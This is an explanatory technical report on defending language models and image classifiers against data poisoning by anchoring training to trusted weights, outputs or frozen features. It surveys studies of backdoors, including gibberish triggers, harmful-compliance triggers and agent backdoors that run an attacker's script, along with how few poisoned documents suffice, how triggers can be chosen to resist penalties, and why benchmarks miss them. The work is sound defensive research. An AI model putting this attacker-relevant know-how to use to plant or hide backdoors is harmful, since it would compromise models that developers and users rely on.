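# Anchoring training to prior knowledge as a defence against poisoned data

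## Poisoned data and what it means to anchor training to prior knowledge

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data. The developer unknowingly trains on them, and the model then behaves in a way the attacker chose. Large language models are vulnerable because developers pretrain them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular use, on data that may also come from outsiders.

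One family of defences restricts training without changing the data. The developer picks a trusted reference, called the anchor, such as the weights of an earlier model or the outputs of a model presumed clean, and limits how far the new model can move from it during training.

### How training moves a model

A neural network computes its outputs from a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Training looks for weights that make the loss small, the loss being a number for how badly the model's output misses the one in the training example. Gradient descent does this by many small corrections. At each step the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient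 Shaping*, give the standard rule for m examples, which in slightly different notation is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (1/m) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the weights at step t, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the weights move by the average of the updates that each example would produce on its own.

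Small updates from a repeated poisoned example can add up to a large change, as a model with a single weight w illustrates. Suppose w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the attacker's example has the loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The first appearance of the example moves the weight to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. The weight reaches 0.65 after ten appearances and 0.96 after thirty, though no single step exceeds 0.1.

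Ordinary examples in a real dataset push the model in different directions and partly cancel out, while examples that share a fixed planted pattern all push it the same way. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) approximates the combined gradient of N such examples in a batch as N times a single gradient belonging to the pattern. Hong and colleagues compared clean and poisoned gradients on small models that classify pictures of clothing, and found that the poisoned gradients were longer and pointed in a different direction from the clean ones. The gap in length widened when they retrained a model that already knew the clean data, because it had little left to learn from the clean examples and their gradients had shrunk.

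### What the attacker may want

The crudest aim of poisoning is general damage. For example, an attacker who randomly flips labels in a spam filter's training set makes the filter misjudge ordinary mail. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured this kind of harm in language models by training matched pairs, one on clean text and one on text with a known share of corrupted tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It then compared their perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The damage depended on the proportion of poisoned data, with the relative increase in perplexity following a power law, roughly C·εᵃ, where ε is that proportion and the exponent a changes with model size and training time.

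A targeted error is narrower, introducing one wrong answer or one slanted preference and leaving everything else intact. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted passages that favoured one company of a rival pair, such as Boeing and Airbus, in the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted text made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. The models came to assign higher probability to sentences praising the favoured company than to the same sentences with the names swapped. Fine-tuning on clean data removed much of this effect, and removed more of it in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million.

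A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace the idea in deep learning to image classifiers, where an attacker digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training images so that the model would misread a stop sign with a sticker. Two numbers describe such an attack: the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, and clean performance, which is how well the model does on all other inputs. A competent attacker keeps clean performance normal, so ordinary tests reveal nothing wrong because they do not contain the trigger.

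### How much poison a backdoor needs

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the corpus, typically 0.1%. This made larger models look safer, because they train on more text and would therefore require more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by pretraining models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each corpus and ran every configuration with three random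 seeds, for 72 models in all.

The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says each one began with up to 1,000 characters of a normal training document, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens. The researchers then gave each model 300 clean text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. They considered the backdoor to be working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

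With 100 documents the attack failed at every size. With 250 it worked at every size.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Perplexity increase late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400–500 |

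The last column comes from Anthropic's charts, and the shares for the two middle sizes are calculated from the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. The smallest model, which had the highest share of poison, ended with the weakest backdoor. With 500 poisoned documents, the four curves nearly coincide. The curves also rose after a similar number of poisoned documents at each size, somewhere between 100 and 250, and a little earlier for the larger models.

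Souly and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But when the team packed more of the poison into each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total to succeed. The team suspects that success depends on the number of successive gradient steps that contain some poison. If so, ten poisoned examples spread over ten steps would have more effect than ten in one step.

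Fine-tuning gave the same result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through the company's public interface, the German backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. The learning rate mattered far more, as cutting it sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

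The extra clean data does not cancel the poison, probably in part because clean examples do not contain the trigger and so do little to weaken the planted association. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses the effect mathematically in a very simple model, a single artificial neuron. If the neuron cannot learn new features, the required trigger strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2) as the poisoned fraction π shrinks. If it can, training builds a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Diluting the poison 10,000-fold then calls for a trigger 10 times as strong, rather than 100 times, so the required strength still depends on corpus size, but only weakly.

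The study has limits that affect how far to trust the number 250. Gibberish is easy to teach, since the model only has to stop making sense, and the team chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether such a backdoor survives the full fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through. In their smaller tests, further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, sometimes almost to nothing. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code.

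One later experiment suggests that 250 documents may not be enough to plant a harder behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run the attacker's script. After clean fine-tuning, 250 documents produced no successes at any of the three sizes. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, on the order of 500,000 documents, and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts. These figures do not establish a new threshold, because the low-dose runs used a single seed each and success did not vary consistently with model size. With a rare string as the trigger, the same 50,000 documents gave success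 rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Hu and colleagues also measured success after fine-tuning, while Souly and colleagues mostly measured it before, so the difficulty of the behaviour is not the only difference between the two studies.

### The anchor and the general objective

Write L(θ) for the average loss on the training data, poison included, and D(θ, A) for some measure of the distance between the model and the anchor A. Anchored training looks for the weights that minimise

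L(θ) + λ · D(θ, A)

The strength λ is the weight given to staying near the anchor, relative to fitting the data. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and at a very large λ the model stays at the anchor and learns nothing from the data. The second term is a regulariser, meaning a term or rule that favours some solutions over others.

With a smooth penalty, each step combines the push from the batch with a pull back towards the anchor, which grows as the model moves away. The pull acts on every step, including the great majority whose batches hold only clean examples. This is the main reason to expect anchoring to help against rare, repeated poison, because clean data alone does little to counteract the trigger, and the anchor pulls against any change that the rest of the data does not keep reinforcing. None of the experiments above tested this, though the learning-rate result of Souly and colleagues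 fits it loosely, since smaller steps also keep a model nearer to where it started.

The anchor has to be clean, because if the earlier state already contains a backdoor, the constraint tends to preserve it. A model pretrained from scratch on web text has no trusted earlier state, so the approach suits fine-tuning and later updates better than first pretraining. Hu and colleagues built agents whose last training stage included a mild penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution over outputs differs from another. Such a penalty normally holds a model near its state at the start of the stage, and here that state was already poisoned. For the 4-billion-parameter agent with the file-path trigger, attack success was 91.3% before the stage and 92.7% after it.

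A developer can apply the constraint at four places:

- the weights, by penalising their distance from trusted earlier weights;
- each example's update, by gradient clipping, which scales down an example's gradient when its length exceeds a set limit;
- the outputs, by penalising divergence from those of a frozen reference model;
- the permitted directions, by letting the weights move only within a chosen subspace, for instance the span of known good updates.

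Penalties on weights and on outputs fit the formula directly. A hard limit on directions fits if D is zero for permitted moves and infinite for all others. Clipping, also a hard rule, fits more loosely because it slows the model's departure from its starting point but never pulls it back. Hong and colleagues found that poisoned gradients tended to be longer than clean ones, which gives some reason to try clipping, and that they pointed in different directions, which gives some reason to try limiting directions.

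The weight penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that before seeing the data the developer believes the right weights lie near θ₀, with a Gaussian (bell-curve) spread of variance σ² in every direction. If the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, then by Bayes' rule, the most probable weights after seeing n examples are those that minimise Σℓᵢ(θ) + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²). Dividing by n gives the anchored objective with D = ½‖θ − θ₀‖² and λ = 1/(nσ²). A squared penalty is therefore a Gaussian prior centred on the anchor, and a large λ corresponds to high confidence in the old weights. A weakness of this form of Bayes' rule is that it treats every example as independent evidence, so a document planted 250 times counts as 250 separate pieces of evidence, and with σ fixed, enough copies will override any prior. Holding λ fixed while the dataset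 grows is equivalent to using a prior that tightens with n. This gives new data less weight than textbook Bayesian updating would, which is arguably right where outsiders can add data at will.

### Why not filter the data instead

The obvious alternative to anchoring is to find the poisoned examples and delete them, but this requires an assumption about what poison looks like. Hong and colleagues give the example of RONI, a filter based on the assumption that a poisoned example will reduce the model's accuracy. A targeted attack that doesn't reduce accuracy can evade it.

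Filtering is harder when an attack needs few poisoned documents. If 250 are enough and the filter catches nine in ten, the attacker can plant 2,500. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would have to catch almost every poisoned document. Their most effective poisoned documents were also the least conspicuous. They mentioned the trigger and the command in ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software change, and gave the 92.7% success rate reported above, compared with 3.2% for imitation chat transcripts.

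Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text gets through the filters that developers already use. They simulated comments posted under web pages and followed them through text extraction and the cleaning steps of a public pretraining corpus. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 72% of the planted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those survived cleaning, so about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. At that rate an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which is feasible with automated posting. The planted comments survived at about the same rate as genuine ones. The filters checked language and quality. A purpose-built detector might do better, but its developers would again have to know what to look for.

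Anchoring instead requires the developer to have a trusted starting point and to accept losing some of what the model could learn from the new data, because the constraint cannot distinguish poisoned patterns from legitimate ones that are equally rare. Developers can also combine anchoring with a filter, so that the filter reduces the number of poisoned examples and the anchor limits the effect of those that remain.

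## Choosing the anchor: what it holds back and what it costs

An anchor limits the changes that legitimate data makes to a model as well as those that poisoned data makes. A model that learns a single number shows the size of both effects. Its figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

### One number, some poison and an anchor

Suppose the model is one weight w, and each training example is a number z that w should match. The loss on an example is ½(w − z)², and the penalty for leaving the anchor a is (λ/2)(w − a)². Setting the derivative of the average loss plus the penalty to zero gives

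w = (mean of z + λa) / (1 + λ)

The result is a weighted average of the data and the anchor, with weights 1 and λ. If the true value is 1 and the attacker sets 5% of the examples to 10, the mean of the data is 1.45, and ordinary training ends there. With λ = 4 and an anchor of 0.9, perhaps estimated from an older and smaller clean dataset, training ends at 1.01.

That result is partly luck. The poison raises the mean by 0.45, and a fifth of this, 0.09, gets through. The anchor is 0.1 too low, and four fifths of that error, 0.08, also gets through. The two errors nearly cancel. If the anchor had been 0.1 too high, its error would have added to the poison's.

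| Data | Right answer | Mean of the data | Anchor | w at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% poison | 1 | 1.45 | 0.9 | 1.01 |
| 5% poison | 1 | 1.45 | 1.1 | 1.17 |
| 5% poison | 1 | 1.45 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 20% poison | 1 | 2.80 | 0.9 | 1.28 |
| Clean, but the truth has moved | 3 | 3.00 | 0.9 | 1.32 |

With zero as the anchor, the penalty does more harm than the poison did. The last two rows show the main difficulty, which is that the penalty holds back real changes as well as poison. Subtracting a from both sides of the formula gives w − a = (mean of z − a)/(1 + λ), so at λ = 4 only one fifth of any change in the mean reaches w. If the true value moves to 3, the model reaches only 1.32, about where 20% poison would have taken it. If two ninths of the examples were poison, about 22%, the mean would be exactly 3 and the two cases would give the same answer. The objective cannot distinguish them,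 so the developer needs some outside reason to trust the anchor more than the data.

The developer also cannot count on choosing λ so that the errors cancel, because the right value depends on the share of poison. With the anchor at 0.9, they cancel at λ = 4.5 for 5% poison and at λ = 18 for 20%. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) criticises an earlier defence because its evaluation assumed that the defender knew this share, which is generally unknown in practice.

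### Why rare signals lose most

In a large model, most examples have no bearing on most of what the weights encode. Take one direction in which the weights can move, and suppose that only a share s of the examples bears on it. Those examples all fit best at the value b, and the rest have zero gradient there. The average loss along this direction is s · ½(w − b)², while the penalty still applies in full. The minimum is at

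w = a + (b − a) · s/(s + λ)

If a signal appears in a fraction s of the training examples and the anchor has strength λ, the signal's weight moves s/(s + λ) of the way from the anchor to the value that fits those examples. With λ = 0.05, the weight moves 95% of the way for a signal in every example, 67% for one in 10% of examples, 17% for one in 1%, and 2% for one in 0.1%.

Anchoring can hold back a backdoor because the trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, so s is the share of poison, which is usually tiny. Behaviour that the ordinary data supports throughout loses only a few per cent. But the formula doesn't account for intent, so anchoring holds back a true fact as much as an equally rare planted one. If 1% of a hospital's records document a real drug interaction, the model also moves only 17% of the way towards learning it. A developer who can vouch for those records can include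 ten copies of each, which raises their share to about 9% and their effect to about 65%. An attacker who can post more copies can strengthen the poison in the same way.

A classifier changes its answer once the evidence for one class outweighs the evidence for another, so a trigger weakened to 17% of its strength may fail completely or still work every time, rather than 17% of the time. In a linear model, an attacker can recover the full effect by making the trigger six times as strong when the model is used. Whether that is possible depends on the setting, since a sticker on a road sign, for example, can only be so large.

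### A fuller theory of the same effect

The example leaves out any resistance from the clean data. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) includes it in an analysis of backdoors in linear classifiers. The data fall into two classes, each with a bell-curve spread, and training penalises the squared distance of the weights from zero. The attacker takes a share φ of the training set, all from one class, adds a trigger of strength α to each example in a fixed direction, and relabels them as the other class.

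Their solution becomes simple under three conditions: a squared loss, far more examples than dimensions, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes. For a small share of poison, the weight that the classifier learns along the trigger direction is then approximately

(c/α) · φα² / (φα² + λ + V)

Here V is the variance of the clean data along that direction, and c is a number between 1 and 2. The second factor has the same form as s/(s + λ), with φα² in place of s and λ + V in place of λ. Variation in the clean data along the trigger direction weakens the backdoor, because a large weight there would add noise to the predictions on clean examples.

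Flynn and colleagues prove that the most damaging trigger lies in the direction where the clean data vary least. V is smallest there, so λ supplies a larger share of the resistance than in any other direction. A well-informed attacker would therefore choose the kind of trigger that a penalty does most to resist. Flynn and Granziol's earlier *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) could not show this because it assumed that clean data vary equally in every direction.

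The attacker can also adjust the strength of the trigger in the training examples. The learned weight is greatest when α² = (λ + V)/φ. It falls beyond that point because a small weight is enough to classify poisoned examples with very strong triggers. The maximum weight is proportional to the square root of φ/(λ + V), so quadrupling λ + V halves it. With a fixed weak trigger, the same change would cut the learned weight to about a quarter.

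Flynn and colleagues also found the peak in trigger strength and the advantage of low-variance directions in an image network, ResNet-18, trained on two classes of small photographs with 5% of the data poisoned. They propose no defence. Because they anchor the weights to zero, their work supports anchoring to trusted weights only indirectly.

### A possible reading of the constant-number result

The formula s/(s + λ) suggests one explanation for why roughly the same number of poisoned documents worked at every corpus size in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Without an anchor, λ is zero and the fraction equals 1 for any share of poison, however small. The outcome then depends on how many poisoned examples the model has trained on.

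In the earlier single-weight case, with one example per step and a learning rate of 0.1, thirty poisoned examples move the weight 96% of the way to the attacker's value, whether training lasts 3,000 steps or 300,000. With an anchor at λ = 0.05, the weight hovers around 17% of the way in the 3,000-step run and around 0.2% in the 300,000-step run. If large models behaved like this, an anchor would make an attack's success depend again on the poisoned share of the corpus, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger corpus.

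One of Souly and colleagues' smaller experiments is consistent with the idea that a clean starting point helps only when something holds the model near it. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean pretraining and trained each on purely poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches, so four times as much earlier clean training gave no visible protection.

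*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) offers a theoretical argument for the same conclusion. It gives a bound under which an attack's chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, while the loss of clean accuracy grows with their share of the training data. The proof assumes that each poisoned example contributes independently to the shift in the weights. An anchor would break that assumption, because its pull grows with the total shift so far.

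This explanation is still a conjecture. Developers commonly pretrain with weight decay, a mild pull towards zero, so λ is rarely zero even in ordinary training. The explanation holds only if that pull is too weak to matter over a whole run. In the one-weight model, it matters only once the learning rate times λ times the number of steps approaches 1. The optimisers used for language models also rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size, which amplifies rare signals, and the formula does not include this effect. Repeating the experiment with an anchor would test the explanation directly, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

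### Candidate anchors compared

Each candidate moves the question of trust to a different place.

| Anchor | What must be clean | How to check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | No check needed | Weakens everything the model learns |
| Pretrained weights | The whole pretraining corpus and the weight file | Verify the file's origin; search the model for triggers | Slows all new learning |
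| The last model in a series | The data of every earlier round | Test each version before it becomes the anchor | Small shifts can accumulate |
| A reference model's outputs | Its behaviour on the inputs used for comparison | Compare it with a model of separate origin | Passes on the reference's mistakes |
| A trusted set | Every example in it | Read the examples and trace their sources | Covers few rare cases |
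| A pool of adapters | Each adapter and the model beneath it | Test each adapter separately | Blocks whatever the pool cannot express |

The oldest choice of anchor is zero. Ridge regression, which *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) includes in its study of poisoned regression, adds λ · ½‖w‖² to the loss to penalise large weights, usually to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. An attacker cannot tamper with zero, but it contains no prior knowledge. A penalty strong enough to suppress a planted signal would also suppress most of the real ones, as the result of 0.29 in the illustration suggests.

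Pretrained weights contain a great deal of knowledge. A checksum can confirm that the file is the one the developer released, but it cannot show what was in the training data. Using the last model in a series as the anchor means also trusting the data from every later training round.

A reference model does not have to share the new model's architecture or weights, because only its outputs serve as the anchor. The developer can choose one from another source, so that an attacker has to compromise both models. The protection is weaker if both learned from the same public web pages. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, object that building a clean teacher model is often impractical.

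A trusted set is the easiest anchor for people to inspect, but its size limits its accuracy. If clean examples vary with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 100 of them is typically off by 0.1, the same error as the anchor of 0.9 in the illustration. Cutting the error to 0.02 takes 2,500 examples. A more accurate anchor allows a stronger penalty because it adds less error. A set small enough for people to read will also miss many of the rare facts that a strong penalty prevents the model from learning.

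An adapter is a small weight update trained on top of a frozen model. A developer with a pool of good adapters can require each new update to be a combination of them. The anchor is then a set of permitted changes rather than a single point.

### A frozen feature extractor

The strictest way to anchor weights is to freeze some of them, which is equivalent to setting λ to infinity for those weights and zero for the rest. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how much damage poisoning can still do under this defence. A feature extractor is the part of an image network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Lu and colleagues used extractors pretrained without labels, assumed these were trustworthy, and trained only a final linear layer on labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

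In their harshest test, the attacker added faint noise to every training image, chosen to predict the image's label. A network that relies on this noise does badly on clean images. Each cell below gives test accuracy after training on clean data and after training on poisoned data.

| How training starts | ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all free to change | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.42% → 18.89% |
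| Pretrained extractor, all weights free | 95.22% → 68.79% | 95.09% → 66.05% |
| Pretrained extractor, frozen | 89.71% → 82.16% | 93.03% → 85.15% |

Poisoning lowered accuracy by 75 points when training began from random weights, by 26 when it began from the CIFAR-10 extractor's pretrained weights, and by under 8 when that extractor was also frozen. The random-start figures come from an earlier study, so that comparison is less exact than the others. Freezing lowered accuracy on clean data by 5.5 points with this extractor and by 2.1 points with the one pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

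These figures give a rough estimate of when freezing is worthwhile. Compared with training all the weights from the same pretrained start, freezing the CIFAR-10 extractor loses 5.5 points of accuracy if the data are clean and gains 13.4 if they are poisoned. Freezing therefore gives higher average accuracy if the chance of such an attack exceeds about 29%, or about 10% for the ImageNet extractor. This is an extreme case, because the attack alters every training image, which few attackers can do.

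A pretrained start helped here even with all weights free to change, while in the Pythia experiment more clean pretraining made no difference to the backdoor. This may be because the tasks differ. Here, useful features predict the same labels as the noise, so a network that already has good features gains less from learning the noise, whereas useful features don't predict the output tied to a backdoor trigger.

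Lu and colleagues also designed attacks for the frozen setting, in which the attacker adds a limited number of images. With 1,500 poisoned images (3% of the training set), an existing attack that kept the images looking normal lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. A new attack first computed which features would mislead the final layer, then searched for ordinary-looking images that produced them. It lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, or by 14.4 when the attacker accepted more visible distortion.

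Attacks generally did more damage with the ImageNet extractor, perhaps because the new task differed from the one it was trained on. With this extractor, the milder form of the new attack caused a 21.5-point drop. However, about 12% of the attack's poisoned images had abnormally large pixel values, and deleting them reduced the drop to 7.2 points. Here, combining the anchor with a simple filter worked better than using the anchor alone.

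All these attacks aimed at general damage, so the experiments do not show that freezing prevents backdoors. It may not always do so, because the final layer can still learn to respond to a trigger that the frozen features already register.

### When the anchor is poisoned

If the anchor contains a backdoor, clean data barely constrain the direction that encodes it, so s is close to zero and the weight stays at the anchor for any positive λ. A developer who knows the trigger can add counterexamples. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) does this by inserting the trigger into ordinary text and leaving the normal continuation in place. But the anchor weakens this correction too, and with λ = 0.05, counterexamples in 1% of the data remove only 17% of the backdoor.

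Luong and Chen measured how well backdoors survive clean fine-tuning. They planted triggers in three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. The triggers were the rare string "mn" and a short sentence about a 3D movie. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data to judge film reviews, judge product reviews, or decide whether a sentence is grammatical. In one set of runs, they trained all the weights. In another, they used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank adapter with far fewer trainable parameters than the full weight matrix.

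After LoRA, attack success was between 84% and 100% in all 18 combinations of model, trigger and task. Full fine-tuning reduced it more in some of them. For RoBERTa on film reviews with the "mn" trigger, attack success was 13.75% after full fine-tuning and 99.74% after LoRA, at nearly the same clean accuracy. On the grammar task, however, attack success stayed above 98% after full fine-tuning for every model and trigger.

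Luong and Chen argue that LoRA's updates are too small, compared with the original weights, to override the backdoor. In a linear model, they show that scaling up the update eventually overrides the backdoor, provided the update favours the correct label more than it responds to the trigger. The scale that guarantees this is proportional to σ_pre/σ_Δ, where σ_pre is the largest factor by which the original weight matrix can stretch an input and σ_Δ is the same quantity for the update. An anchor penalty keeps σ_Δ small, which raises that scale. LoRA has no such penalty, but its small updates have a similar effect.

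Their remedy does the opposite of anchoring. It randomly switches off part of the original weights during training, penalises updates that line up with those weights' main directions, and finally enlarges the update to match the original weights in strength. For LLaMA on film reviews with the "mn" trigger, attack success fell to 2.31%. The method worked less well on the grammar task with the sentence trigger, where attack success was still 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa.

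Removing an old backdoor therefore requires large changes to the model, whereas a strong penalty is meant to keep out new ones by keeping changes small. A single training run under such a penalty is poorly suited to doing both, so a developer who doubts the starting model should clean it first and then use the cleaned model as the anchor.

### Checking an anchor before relying on it

Standard benchmarks are a poor check for backdoors. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia model with the original on eight of them, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models with a command-running backdoor averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the attacker's command.

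Testing at the wrong stage can also miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' models barely showed the backdoor right after pretraining, even with the trigger present, because they had not yet learned the chat format the test used. Fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format, and attack success rose to 92.0% in the largest model with a file-path trigger. A developer who tested only the pretrained model might have accepted it as an anchor. It is safer to also test a copy that has been through the intended fine-tuning.

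More specialised checks look for the backdoor itself. Souly and colleagues' survey of defences includes methods that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour or from suspicious neurons, and classifiers trained to tell backdoored models from normal ones by their internals. Searches for strange strings suit triggers like "mn" but would probably miss an ordinary-looking file path.

A developer should first try the check on a model with a known backdoor, because a clean result on the anchor means little if the check misses known backdoors. One option is Gaperon, a language model used in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, which has language-switching backdoors from its original pretraining. A developer can also plant a backdoor in a copy of the intended anchor.

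## Penalising distance from the anchor and setting the strength

There are three common ways to penalise the distance between the weights and their anchor, all with short formulas. The main difficulty is choosing the penalty strength λ, because the data normally used to choose it may be poisoned.

### Weight decay, L2-SP and EWC

Weight decay takes zero as the anchor and adds

(λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of this term is λθ, so each step of gradient descent shrinks every weight by the factor 1 − ηλ and also applies the usual update from the data. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, a weight that the data never affect loses 0.1% of its value per step and half of it in about 700 steps.

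L2-SP, which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed in 2018 for adapting image networks to new tasks, moves the anchor to the pretrained weights θ⁰. (SP stands for "starting point".) The penalty is

(λ/2) · ‖θ_S − θ_S⁰‖² + (β/2) · ‖θ_N‖²

Here S denotes the weights that the new model shares with the pretrained one, and N denotes new weights, such as an output layer for a new set of labels. The new weights have no trusted values to anchor them, so they get ordinary weight decay with a separate strength β. An attacker can therefore still plant a backdoor in the output layer, as with a frozen feature extractor.

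Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a network from forgetting an old task while it learns another. It adds

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θ* is the weights after the old task and Fᵢ measures how much weight i matters to that task. To estimate Fᵢ, the developer takes the derivative of the log-probability of the model's output with respect to the weight, squares it, and averages over the old task's data. The penalty holds important weights tightly and lets unimportant ones move almost freely.

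EWC's penalty suits preserving old skills, but it may be a poor defence against backdoors. Its effective strength for weight i is λFᵢ, so a signal present in a fraction s of the examples moves its weight a fraction s/(s + λFᵢ) of the way to the value that fits the signal. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and λ = 0.05, the weight moves 2% of the way when Fᵢ is 10, 17% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 0.01. A trigger that never occurs in the old data is likely to act through weights with a low Fᵢ. In a linear model with a squared loss, Fᵢ is proportional to the mean square of feature i in the old data, and Flynn and colleagues proved that the most damaging trigger lies where the clean data vary least. EWC would therefore give the least resistance to the triggers a well-informed attacker would choose. Adding a constant to every Fᵢ restores some resistance for all weights and turns the penalty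 into a mixture of EWC and L2-SP. This argument rests on the simple model, not on an experiment.

### A penalty compared with a hard limit

A hard limit sets a radius r and looks for the weights with the lowest loss among those within distance r of the anchor. The training program can enforce it by projection. Whenever a step ends outside the radius, the program moves the weights straight back towards the anchor until they lie on the boundary:

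θ ← θ₀ + r · (θ − θ₀)/‖θ − θ₀‖

For a single dataset, a penalty on distance from the anchor and a limit on that distance can give the same result, because the weights that minimise the penalised loss also have the lowest unpenalised loss of any weights at least as close to the anchor. The penalty and the limit behave differently when the data change. The table uses the one-weight model again, where the right answer is 1, the anchor is 0.9 and poisoned examples have the value 10 unless stated otherwise.

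| Data | Mean of the data | Penalty, λ = 4 | Hard limit, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 5% poison | 1.45 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 20% poison | 2.80 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| 20% poison with the value 100 | 20.80 | 4.88 | 1.10 |
| Clean, but the truth has moved to 3 | 3.00 | 1.32 | 1.10 |

On clean data the limit causes no error, because the correct weight lies inside it, while the penalty still pulls the weight 0.08 too low. The penalty also lets through a fifth of whatever the attacker adds, however extreme, whereas the limit caps the damage at a known value. However, the limit also holds the weight at 1.10 when the correct value really has moved beyond that.

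In a large model, a limit on total distance protects less than the table suggests. Suppose legitimate fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 10, and a backdoor needs a distance of 1 in an unrelated direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, both together need a distance of √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05. To exclude the backdoor without restricting legitimate learning, a developer would have to set the radius to within half a per cent, and no developer knows the distance that precisely. A tighter radius does hold back the backdoor, but it acts like a penalty with some positive λ, so it also weakens legitimate rare signals.

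A limit on weights also limits behaviour only indirectly. In a linear model, the output on an input x can change by at most r‖x‖, which is a usable bound if inputs have a maximum size. In a deep network, changes in one layer pass through all the later ones, so a small change in weights can still produce a large change in output.

### Why a guarantee for noisy labels does not cover an attacker

Wei Hu, Zhiyuan Li and Dingli Yu proved in 2020 that penalising distance from a network's initial weights allows it to learn from randomly corrupted labels and still do well on clean data. Random corruption is a milder problem than deliberate poisoning. Their bound on the error does not depend on the size of the network and is comparable to the bound without label noise. The proof applies to very wide networks, whose weights move so little in training that the output is almost linear in them.

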